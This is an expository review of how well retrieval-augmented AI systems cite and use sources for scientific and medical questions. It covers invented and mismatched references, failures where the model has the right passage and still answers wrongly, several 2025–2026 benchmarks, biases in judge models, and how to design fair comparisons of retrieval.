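A cited answer can fail because its sources don't support it, or because the system finds the right passage and still gets the answer wrong. Systems that search the web now seem to invent few medical references, but in a 2026 test of three such models, between 11.5% and 29.6% of references were still flawed in some way. In another 2026 test, a small model answered at most 4 of 100 questions about superconductors correctly, and did only somewhat better when given the right passage.

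### Three kinds of citation failure

Suppose a system tells an oyster farmer that treated hatchery water raises larval survival. The citation for this can fail in three ways:

- Invented source: the system cites a paper that does not exist.
- Real source that does not support the claim: the paper exists, but it measured shell thickness and not survival.
- True claim with no source: the water does raise survival, but the system cites nothing.

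A program can catch most invented sources by looking them up, but checking whether a real source supports a claim requires reading the source. If a claim has no source, the reader has to research it from scratch to find out whether it is true.

Some citations are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Reviewers in *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, allowed for links that led to a different source from the one named, but one that still contained the information. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate because it is out of date, studied the wrong people or had a weak design.

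### Fewer invented references, but many wrong ones

GPT-4o invented most of its citations when OpenScholar's developers tested it without retrieval. Other early studies of biomedical references put the invented share at 30% to 69%, according to *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers.

Recent reports of wrong medical citations are based on a 2026 preprint by Shin and colleagues, which Yesil Science summarizes in *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). The researchers had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search turned on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems with 11.5% of references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

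Only 0.6% of these errors were invented references, which means roughly one or two in every 1,000 references were invented. This rate is far lower than the earlier figures, but the newer models could search, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of retrieval.

In 77% of the errors, the reference gave a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. Yesil Science describes these as real papers cited for claims they never made, but a wrong number doesn't establish that, because the title might still lead to a paper that supports the claim. A reference with no errors might also cite a paper that doesn't support the claim. The study is therefore good evidence about whether references are correct, but much weaker evidence about whether they support the text.

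Shin and colleagues also tested using a language model to check each reference. On 270 references that experts had judged, it caught 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208 (1.4%). Such a check could remove most of the bad references, at least in cardiology.

Other systems still cite sources that don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten somewhat older systems cited. They counted an address as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research product, which cited 113 addresses per report, about 15 of which probably never existed. These figures may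 be somewhat too high because the archive does not hold every page that once existed.

The two deep research agents together invented links at a higher rate (10.7%) than the eight models with ordinary search (4.8%). But Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects its results. OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%, lower than six of the eight models with ordinary search. Deep research therefore does not necessarily lead to more invented links.

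Rao and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool that tests links. The share of broken links, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell to under 1%, although another breakdown in the paper still classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were broken.

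A real source that replaces an invented one may still not support the claim. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems that write medical research papers and found that between 2.9% and 36.8% of their references were invented. Adding a step that checked and repaired references raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. According to a review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, this step confirmed only that the new references existed, not that they were relevant to the claims.

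### Whether the sources support the answer

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, which tests whether cited sources support the medical statements in a model's answer. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model used retrieval. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that medical RAG systems cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

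*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to nine commercial systems, using 303 questions. Some of the systems were ordinary answer engines, and most of the others were deep research products. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 of the questions, including one about the main models used in computational hydrology. The other 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels.

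For each answer, the researchers split the text into statements, downloaded the listed sources and had a judge model decide which sources supported which statements. They then compared this with the citations in the answer. In their worked example, an answer has six relevant statements, five sources and seven citations:

- No source supports one of the six statements, so 17% are unsupported.
- Four of the seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 57%. This is the same idea as citation precision.
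- There are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so citation thoroughness is 40%.

These are the results for GPT-5 with ordinary search and for five deep research products, as of August 2025:

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
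| GPT-5 with search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

The judge model made about 80,000 of these decisions. Two people made 100 of the same kind by hand, and their correlation with the judge was 0.62, which is only moderate agreement. The researchers also could not download about 15% of the sources, often because of paywalls. A statement could therefore count as unsupported even if its source backed it up, which is a particular risk with scientific papers.

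Some of the study's figures are hard to believe. On average, a Perplexity report had about seven relevant statements, and the sources supported fewer than one of them. Yet it had about six citations, more than half of which were accurate. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. GPT-5 deep research scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures, and its 12.5% figure is 100% minus that same number. Such a match would be a surprising coincidence. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

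*DeepTRACE*'s citation accuracy figures are more credible than its extreme figures for unsupported statements. Perplexity's 58.0% is close to the 55.7 out of 100 its deep research product scored for citation support in an earlier test on common web questions. *DeepTRACE* is therefore reasonable evidence that commercial products in 2025 often attached the wrong source to a statement, but not a sound basis for ranking them.

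Good citations also don't make an answer balanced. On the debate questions, between 55% and 95% of the answers from these six systems presented only one side. A scientist who builds an assumption into a question may get well-sourced support for it and never see the contrary evidence.

GPT-5's deep research reports averaged 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or about 200 citations per report. Checking them by hand would take more than three hours at one minute per citation. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes measuring this effort by asking whether a person can verify a report faster than they could redo the research. It also proposes separate measures of whether a reader can trace a claim to a source and whether the source supports the claim.

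### Right passage, wrong answer

While citation checks start from the finished answer, another kind of test starts from a passage known to contain the answer and follows it through the system. In *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, Iorsh, Kapitonov and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on research about superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature.

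The researchers wrote 100 questions from papers in their collection and recorded the papers and passages that answered each one. A third of the questions asked for the critical temperature of a named material. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered the questions using four search methods. The researchers prompted it to decline if the evidence was insufficient.

| Search method | Right paper in top 5 | Right passage in top 10 | Declined to answer | Correct overall | Correct when the passage reached the model |
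|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 47% | 23% | 88% | 4% | 18.2% |
| Vector | 35% | 23% | 92% | 2% | 12.5% |
| Both combined | 41% | 14% | 92% | 2% | 16.7% |
| Both, plus extracted data on each material | 39% | 14% | 84% | 4% | 33.3% |

Each method produced between one and four correct answers, so the differences between the percentages in the last column mean little. But with every method, the model failed on at least two-thirds of the questions for which it had the evidence.

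Iorsh and colleagues conclude that the main problem is selecting the evidence. The search did miss many passages, since it found the right paper about twice as often as the right passage. But even if it had always found the right passage, the model would probably still have answered most questions wrongly or declined to answer them. The model's size and caution probably explain much of this. Stronger models can do far better, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the text of new medical guidelines.

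The study also shows that an answer can match its source and still be wrong. With the last method, the model answered 16 questions. The retrieved text supported all 16 answers, but only four were correct. The other 12 typically came from passages about a different sample, compound or physical change.

One test question asked for the critical temperature of the compound NbB₂, which the reference answer gives as 9.5 kelvin. Vector search ranked the right paper second, but the model never received the passage with this figure. It received a fragment that mentioned 39.0 kelvin and gave that as the answer. The fragment may have been about magnesium diboride, a better-known compound with a critical temperature of 39 kelvin. A reader who checked only that the number appeared in the source would have accepted the answer.

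### Scoring each stage separately

*LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this kind of failure. For each question, a system must return the relevant papers, the page containing the evidence and the answer. If the evidence is in a table or figure, the system must also identify which one. Evidence may also come from an equation, the main text or a passage that discusses earlier work.

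The benchmark scores the three outputs separately and also reports how often all three are correct. If a system finds the right papers for 80% of questions, locates the evidence in 75% of those cases, and then answers 80% of those correctly, its combined success rate is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 48%, even though no single stage looks especially weak. Two further settings help find the cause of a failure by giving the system either the right papers or the evidence.

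The public set has 55 questions. A larger collection has 4,978, of which 65% need more than one paper to answer. One question is how much two robot-training methods improved success rates, and on how many real-world tasks. According to the papers, the improvements were 28% on 12 tasks and 42.5% on four. Claude, answering without the papers, gave about 25% on four tasks and 18% on six. Those numbers look plausible, so a reader would have no reason to doubt them without opening the papers.

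The researchers gave every question to three models without retrieval and removed those the models could reliably guess. All three failed on 62% of the remaining questions, and exactly one succeeded on the other 38%. These figures measure how hard the chosen questions are, not how well models do in general. The paper reports no results for systems with retrieval.

The benchmark is also a limited test of open-ended answers, because every question in the larger collection is multiple-choice or asks for a table. The papers come from AI conferences. A model wrote the questions and answers, and the researchers have not yet documented human checks of their quality.

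*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) applies a similar idea to deep research systems that divide work among several models. It samples sentences from each model's output and checks them separately to find which step introduced a citation mistake. This could show whether the model that writes the report misused sound notes or received bad ones.

### Finding one known paper or covering a whole question

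Many studies of RAG test only the search, because this takes few resources and the scoring is clear. *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (Rathi, Chawla and Andreopoulos, 2026) compared six retrieval methods on a collection of 463,971 papers. Llama 3.1 8B wrote two queries from the abstract of each of 9,742 papers, one about the problem and one about the method. This produced 19,484 queries, each with one correct paper.

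The search covered titles, abstracts and subject labels. Each method passed three papers to the same Llama model, which wrote an answer. A judge model then scored each answer from 1 to 5.

| Method | Correct paper in top 3 | Completeness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERT | 94% | 3.13 | 3.94 |
| Rewrite the query, then rerank | 50% | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Rewrite the query | 43% | 2.87 | 3.62 |
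| Ordinary vector search | 47% | 2.85 | 3.60 |
| Merge results from three queries | 41% | 2.78 | 3.55 |
| Model decides whether to search | 47% | 3.09 | 3.54 |

ColBERT won easily. Instead of one vector for a whole text, it keeps a vector for each word or part of a word. It compares every word in the query with its closest match in the paper and adds up the results:

score(query, paper) = sum of each query word's similarity to its closest match in the paper

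ColBERT matches text word by word, which preserves details that a single vector can blur, such as an unusual technique the abstract mentions once. But it also used a different encoder from the other methods, so we can't tell from this test how much of its lead came from the word-by-word matching.

Reranking was the most useful addition to ordinary vector search. Merging several queries made the results worse, and so did letting the model decide whether to search. The model could search only once, so that last setup is not a fair test of search agents.

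Answers to these questions scored between 0.36 and 1.18 points higher when the search found the correct paper. This range covers every method except ColBERT, for which Rathi and colleagues do not give the comparison. But every method scored lowest on completeness, and that score varied little with whether the search succeeded. The method that let the model decide found the correct paper half as often as ColBERT, yet its answers scored almost the same for completeness. The judge saw only the question and the answer, not the papers, so the completeness scores reflect how complete an answer appeared.

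Searching for one known paper also has a different goal from searching for an answer to an open-ended question. One query asks how training mainly on English text affects a model's abilities in other languages. Many papers address this, but only the one the query was based on counts as correct. A search gets full marks for returning that paper with two irrelevant ones, but zero for returning three other good papers.

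The oyster question, by contrast, has four core sub-questions that may each need a different paper. If a search finds the paper it needs 94% of the time, as ColBERT did in this test, four separate searches would find all four papers about 78% of the time (0.94⁴). With ordinary vector search, which succeeded 47% of the time, they would find all four about 5% of the time. Even these estimates assume that the system knows which four searches to run and that the searches fail independently of each other. A single search could not supply all four papers, because the model receives only three.

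The best search method can also change with the type of question. In the superconductor test, keyword search was the best overall at finding the right paper, largely because chemical formulas make excellent search terms. On the five open-ended questions, it found none of the right papers in its top five results, while vector search had a success rate of 40%. Five questions are too few to establish a pattern, but if there is one, an average taken mostly over simple lookups would hide it.

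A search score also depends on how the correct papers are chosen. In *SciRet*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested keyword search, vector search and a combination of the two on 15 questions about COVID-19. They counted the combined method's top three results as the correct ones, so that method found 100% of them in the largest collection. A reranker tested on the smaller collections lowered the score by changing the order of the results. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are circular. The largest collection scored only 10% on a separate measure, which estimates how much of the information needed for an answer is in the retrieved passages.

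## How gains are measured and why the studies disagree

Studies disagree about retrieval partly because they make different comparisons. Two of the best-known results, a 73% win rate for searching by sub-question and a 70% win rate for OpenScholar over experts, do not compare the same model with and without retrieval. Among studies that do, differences in model strength and search quality explain more of the disagreement than answer length does. Credit for citations explains much of GPT-4o's large gain from conventional RAG.

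| Study | Questions | Baseline | Measure | Judge | Words per answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 200 common web questions | RAG without sub-questions | Win rate | GPT-4 | About 300 | Won 73.25% |
| Asai and colleagues | 108 in three sciences | Experts' answers | Preference | Experts | 716 against 290 | OpenScholar-GPT-4o won 70%, GPT-4o without retrieval 32% |
| Asai and colleagues | 100 in computer science | GPT-4o without retrieval | Rubric (60%), general criteria (40%) | Judge model | At most about 2,200 | +7.4 points with conventional RAG, +12.7 with OpenScholar |
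| Yifei and colleagues | 3,750 in 75 fields | Same model without retrieval | Rubric coverage | GPT-4.1 mini | About 250 | −0.6 to −8.9 points with conventional RAG, −0.3 to +4.9 with web search |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 medical | Same model without retrieval | Must-have statements covered | Blinded medical experts | Same instructions for both | Up to 5 points lower |
| Kim and colleagues | 2,374 medical, multiple-choice | Same model without retrieval | Accuracy | Answer key | One option | −2.6 to +2.1 points with conventional RAG, −1.0 to +6.6 with improved RAG |
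| Vollmer and colleagues | 50 on one German guideline | Same model without retrieval | Accuracy out of 5 | Judge model | Shorter with retrieval | +0.64 |

The results are in different units, so a gain of 12.7 points on a score that rewards citations and a loss of 8.9 points of coverage could both be correct for the same pair of answers. The expert comparison is also indirect, because experts compared each system's answers with people's and never chose between GPT-4o's answers with and without retrieval.

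### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate counts how often one system does better, but not by how much. Suppose a baseline covers 5 of 10 core sub-questions in every answer. A new system covers 6 in 73 of 100 answers and 4 in the other 27. A judge who counts correctly will give the new system a 73% win rate, but its mean coverage is

(73 × 6 + 27 × 4) ÷ 100 = 5.46 out of 10, or 54.6%

The gain is less than half a sub-question per answer. The same win rate can also go with a very large gain or with a loss:

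| Covered in the 73 wins | Covered in the 27 losses | Mean coverage | Change from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54.6% | +4.6 points |
| 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 83.8% | +33.8 points |
| 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 43.8% | −6.2 points |

ResearchQA estimates that Perplexity's deep research product would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro without retrieval 82% of the time. Its coverage was 6.5 points higher, a difference of about half a rubric item per question.

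The way they decide wins adds to the mismatch. An answer that the judge model clearly prefers gets 8 points, as much as for covering two rubric items completely. With eight items, an answer that the judge prefers both times can win even if its coverage is almost 25 percentage points lower. This helps explain why Gemini with web search had a much lower rating than Gemini without it, although their coverage was nearly equal.

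### What judge errors do to a result

A judge that makes mistakes changes the win rate too. In the simplest case, it picks the better answer with probability a, whichever system wrote it. If the new system's true win rate is p, then

measured win rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

The first term counts the wins that the judge labels correctly, and the second counts the losses that it labels as wins. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people on 71% of pairs. At that accuracy, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 58%, 90% as 67%, and 100% as 71%.

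The reported 73.25% is above that ceiling. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points, so chance could explain the extra 2. But even a measured rate of 67%, the low end of that margin, would imply that the new system was better about 91% of the time. More likely, either the simple model or the 71% figure does not apply to this comparison. The researchers had measured GPT-4's accuracy on a different set of answers, from WebGPT Comparisons.

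GPT-4 may have found the new pairs easier to judge. If it was right 90% of the time, the measured win rate of 73% corresponds to a true rate of about 79%. Its mistakes may instead have favoured the answers built from sub-questions. If it recognized every win but counted a third of the losses as wins, a true win rate of 60% would also be measured as 73%. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

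Similar arithmetic applies when a judge scores answers one at a time. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an example with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%:

measured score = sensitivity × true score + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true score)

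With this judge, a system that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. A true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24, but the better system still comes out ahead. Researchers can undo the distortion if they have people label a sample of the answers, which gives them estimates of both error rates:

true score = (measured score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

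The problem is more serious when the judge is less accurate on one system's answers than on the other's. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case in which a new system improves the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge's specificity is 95% for both systems, but its sensitivity is 90% for the old system's outputs and 87% for the new one's. As a result, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

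Comparisons of retrieval are especially prone to this problem, because answers with and without it can differ in their wording, citations and level of detail. In ResearchQA, nobody has checked whether GPT-4.1 mini grades both kinds equally accurately. If it were about 3 percentage points less likely to recognize content in RAG answers, that alone could explain Claude Sonnet 4's fall of 1.8 points. Explaining Gemini's fall of 8.9 points would take a difference of about 13 percentage points. These estimates treat each rubric item as either covered or not, but they suggest that uneven grading is much less likely to explain Gemini's result than Claude's or GPT-4.1's.

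*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better. It recommends that researchers justify correcting several models' scores with one set of human labels, because a judge's error rates can differ from model to model.

### How well judge models agree with scientists

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of judge models on long scientific answers. On its website, a researcher asks a question, and two randomly chosen models answer it from the same 30 retrieved passages and abstracts. The researcher then votes for an answer without being told which is better supported. Because both models receive the same material, the votes don't measure whether retrieval helps, but they provide a large set of human choices for testing judge models.

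The researchers collected 20,832 votes. When a second expert judged a sample of the same pairs, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. Experts who judged a pair again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues then asked judge models to predict 2,000 of the votes, leaving out ties, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best at 65.1%, GPT-5 reached 63.2% and GPT-4.1 reached 61.9%. The weakest judges scored under 58%. Later models may do better, although GPT-5 did slightly worse than the older o3.

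Some of the disagreement comes from the human experts' own errors. Two experts agreed 82% of the time here, which is the rate expected if each picks the better answer 90% of the time and they err independently. In that case, a judge that matches 65.1% of their votes would pick the better answer about 69% of the time. By the earlier formula, it would measure a true win rate of 80% as 61%.

Results vary widely between tests. Hwang and colleagues compiled several of these figures, including one from DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports on general topics.

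| Test | Experts agree with each other | Judge model agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 84% | 74% |
| SciArena | 82% | 65% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68% | 71% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55% | 52% |

The rows show that a judge can have low agreement with experts because the experts themselves disagree. On ScholarQA-CS2, the judge agreed with an expert almost as closely as another expert did. The rows don't rank the judges, since some tests allow ties and some compare systems much closer in quality.

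Rubrics slightly improve an AI judge's agreement with experts. On ResearchQA, GPT-4.1 mini matched experts 71% of the time when it chose the better answer directly, and 74% when its choice was combined with rubric scores. Averaging over many answers also helps. Hwang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.25 between the judge and experts on individual questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.40 when they ranked six systems, and 0.60 when they used only comparisons on which the experts agreed.

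### What judges reward besides content

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes to find which features of an answer affect which one voters prefer. They also had four open models judge the same pairs of answers. They measured both the number and the diversity of citations. Ten citations to one paper count as less diverse than ten citations to ten papers.

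An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's lead on a feature changed its chance of winning as follows:

- More diverse citations: up 1.8 percentage points with human judges, and 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four models.
- More citations in total: down 3.5 points with human judges and 12.8 with Skywork, a model trained to judge. The effect was smaller or not significant for the other models.
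- A longer answer: no significant effect on human judges, but a strong advantage with Gemma and Qwen.

Telling the judge models not to favour length changed at most 3% of their verdicts. The models also could not open the cited papers to check whether they supported the text, so they rewarded the mere appearance of varied sources.

Human judges did better at this. Zhao and colleagues found that citations supporting an answer made researchers more likely to vote for it, while irrelevant ones made them less likely to. On Search Arena, a similar site for the general public, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. Zhao's team also found that researchers slightly favoured longer answers and ones with more citations. Hou and colleagues did not find this, probably because they also accounted for citation diversity and for how much of an answer's content was missing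 from its rival.

A judge that rewards varied citations will tend to favour systems with retrieval, which can supply real sources from many papers. This bias could have inflated some of the reported gains. It would not explain the falls in ResearchQA, because it would raise the scores of systems with retrieval.

Labels can also sway a judge model. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, with made-up labels attached. The models favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and both over those labelled as a language model's. They also favoured answers labelled as new. Researchers should therefore hide the source of an answer from judge models as well as from human judges.

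### Stronger models usually gain less

The medical results fit this explanation best. On the JAMA clinical cases, conventional RAG lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for Llama 8B, 0.7 for Llama 70B, 2.2 for GPT-4o and 5.0 for GPT-5.4, so the stronger the model, the larger the loss. On private dermatology records, it raised the accuracy of Llama 8B's first diagnosis by 8.2 points but made little difference to Llama 70B's. Memorized exam questions do not seem to be the cause, because leaving out the few public questions that Kim and colleagues flagged for signs of memorization did not materially change the results.

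ResearchQA also fits fairly well. Gemini had the highest coverage without retrieval and lost the most with it, and Qwen3 32B was second in both. But Claude, the weakest of the four, lost slightly more than GPT-4.1.

OpenScholar's results are mixed on whether weaker models gain more from RAG. On the 100 computer science questions, where the score rewarded citations, GPT-4o gained more from conventional RAG than either of the weaker Llama models. On the 108 questions with expert answers, where the score gave no credit for citations, both Llama models improved and GPT-4o gained almost nothing.

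The test of changed medical guidelines is a clearer exception to the pattern that stronger models gain less from retrieval. With the ToolUniverse search tools, GPT-5 improved more than the weaker GPT-4.1 on both current and older recommendations. GPT-5 had much room to improve on the older recommendations and was evidently better at using the tools. This suggests that strong models usually gain less mainly because they can already answer most test questions without retrieval, and that they can gain more than weak models when they can't.

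### Better searches help, within limits

Search quality has the most direct experimental support, because researchers can change the search and keep the model fixed. On ResearchQA questions, retrieval lowered GPT-4.1's score at first but raised it once the search plans were better. In medicine, the improved system beat conventional RAG for all nine models. The choice of documents also mattered. Searching all the collections together improved results for every type of question, but searching only Wikipedia or only medical references lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases.

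Better search does not guarantee a better answer, though. GPT-5.4 still scored a point lower with the improved system than without retrieval. In the test on meta-analyses, giving GPT-5.4 every eligible study did not make it include more of them.

The effect on written answers is also less certain than the effect on exam scores. Medical experts checked Llama 8B's answers to 45 of the JAMA cases:

| | Without retrieval | Conventional RAG | Improved RAG |
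|---|---|---|---|
| Must-have statements supported by retrieved passages (27 cases) | Not applicable | 33.6% | 41.1% |
| Must-have statements covered in the answer | 42.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| Statements that are correct | 88.8% | 87.4% | 91.1% |

The improved search found evidence for 7.5 points more of the must-have statements, but the answers covered only 1.2 points more, well within the margin of error. The improved system searches with the model's own provisional answer, so it can repeat the model's mistakes. In one child's case, Llama's provisional answer was parvovirus, so the system searched for parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne infection called ehrlichiosis.

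Search quality explains why one study can find a gain where another finds a loss with a similar model. The same improved search raised Llama 8B's score on the medical exams by 6.6 points but GPT-4o's by almost nothing, because the gain also depends on what the model already knows.

### Citations can raise the score without adding content

Citations and excerpts can raise the OpenScholar score even if an answer's content stays the same. This may explain why conventional RAG raised GPT-4o's score by 7.4 points but barely raised its score without citation credit. It may also explain why retrieval raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total in Singh and colleagues' results even though its rubric coverage fell.

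But citation credit cannot explain every gain. When Asai and colleagues gave Llama 8B retrieved passages, a judge model's rating of its answers for coverage alone rose from 3.45 to 4.01 out of 5. The full OpenScholar system also raised GPT-4o's average on the score that excludes citation credit. In the test on the German cancer guideline, the gain was in accuracy.

In the medical study, Kim and colleagues removed the reference lists before experts judged the answers, and found no benefit from conventional RAG. We would expect this if much of RAG's usual advantage comes from the references. That advantage still matters because scientists need real references, but it should be scored separately.

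### Length and rubrics explain less

Length limits matter most in comparisons between different kinds of system. Perplexity's agent covered far more of the ResearchQA rubrics when it could write at any length. But length cannot explain why the same model covered less with conventional RAG, since its answers were slightly longer with retrieval. Removing the limit did not fix this, as conventional RAG's coverage fell by about a point for both models tested. In the German guideline study, answers became shorter and more accurate.

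Length also affects expert ratings less than it affects rubric scores. After Asai and colleagues cut OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers to about half their length, experts rated coverage at 4.6 out of 5 on a sample of 50 questions, compared with an average of 4.4 for the full-length answers on the whole set. The shortened answers would almost certainly have lost some rubric points for missing content. Experts seem to have judged thoroughness relative to length, which may partly explain why expert ratings and rubric scores differ on which systems are most complete.

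Rubric items written from a model's own knowledge could favour answers without retrieval. In ResearchQA, such items could explain the smallest falls but probably not Gemini's. The experts found more faults in these items than in those based on surveys. They flagged some that an answer using real sources can't satisfy, because the items name papers that don't exist.

But coverage can fall without such rubrics. In the medical study, the must-have statements came from experts' answers, and completeness still fell for both models. GPT-4o selected the statements for the exam questions, but it agreed with a medical student on 81% of a sample. People also drafted the rubrics on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost coverage, although they later saw AI answers. Yifei and colleagues could test this explanation by scoring the items from surveys separately from those the model wrote from memory.

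### One search or several

Repeated search seems a good explanation for the ResearchQA results, in which conventional RAG lowered coverage and the best search agents raised it. PaperQA2's results also support this explanation, since the system did better on hard-to-find facts when the model could choose its next step.

Other comparisons contradict it. On long computer science questions, Ai2's fixed pipeline outscored simple search agents with all three models tested, although much of its lead came from citations. Llama 4 Scout included more of the key facts in related-work sections when it ran in OpenScholar than when it ran as a search agent. Conventional RAG, with a single search, produced gains in the OpenScholar and German guideline studies.

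Even within ResearchQA, coverage varied widely among systems that control their own searches. Perplexity's basic search model, Sonar, covered 58.6%, less than any of the four models with conventional RAG. Perplexity's deep research product covered 75.3%. The two may run on different models, so the gap does not measure what extra searches add, but Sonar's result shows that letting a system control its search does not ensure good coverage.

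Extra searches probably help when the first one fails and the model can recognize the failure. They add little when a fixed pipeline already finds enough, or when the model leaves what it finds out of its answer. A proper test would keep the model, tools and documents the same and change only the number of searches allowed.

### A fair comparison

A fair test of retrieval would use the same model with and without it, ask for answers of the same length, and have experts score them without knowing which is which. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* comes closest. Both versions received the same task and citation instructions, and each expert scored all four answers to a question in random order, so a strict expert affected every system's scores. But the main comparison covered only GPT-4o and Llama 8B with conventional RAG. Experts checked the improved system's written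 answers only for Llama 8B, on 45 cases.

Blinding judges takes more than removing the references. The experts in the German guideline study could still tell almost every time which answers had used retrieval. Researchers should ask judges to guess the source of each answer and report how often the guesses are right.

The experts should score content first, with citations removed, and then check the citations. This would show whether retrieval made an answer more complete, better supported or both. Reporting mean coverage for each system, with a margin of error, would avoid the problems of win rates.

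A third version of each answer, written by the model from passages that experts had selected, would help locate failures. The tests on related-work sections and meta-analyses used such passages. If the model did well with them but badly with its own search results, the problem would be the search. If it did badly with both, better searching would not be enough.

The questions also need to include some that the model is unlikely to answer correctly without retrieval, such as those about recent or disputed findings. Studies need to report these results separately from results on established knowledge. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison whenever the model, search method, documents or intended use changes.

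If scores vary between questions as much as they did in ResearchQA, such a test with 200 questions would have a margin of error of up to about 4 points on the difference in coverage. It could detect a fall as large as Gemini's, but not one as small as GPT-4.1's. A test of this size is practical, since the medical study had nine doctors judge answers to 200 questions. Distinguishing a gain of 1 point from no gain with the same relative precision would take about 16 times as many questions, or more than 3,000.
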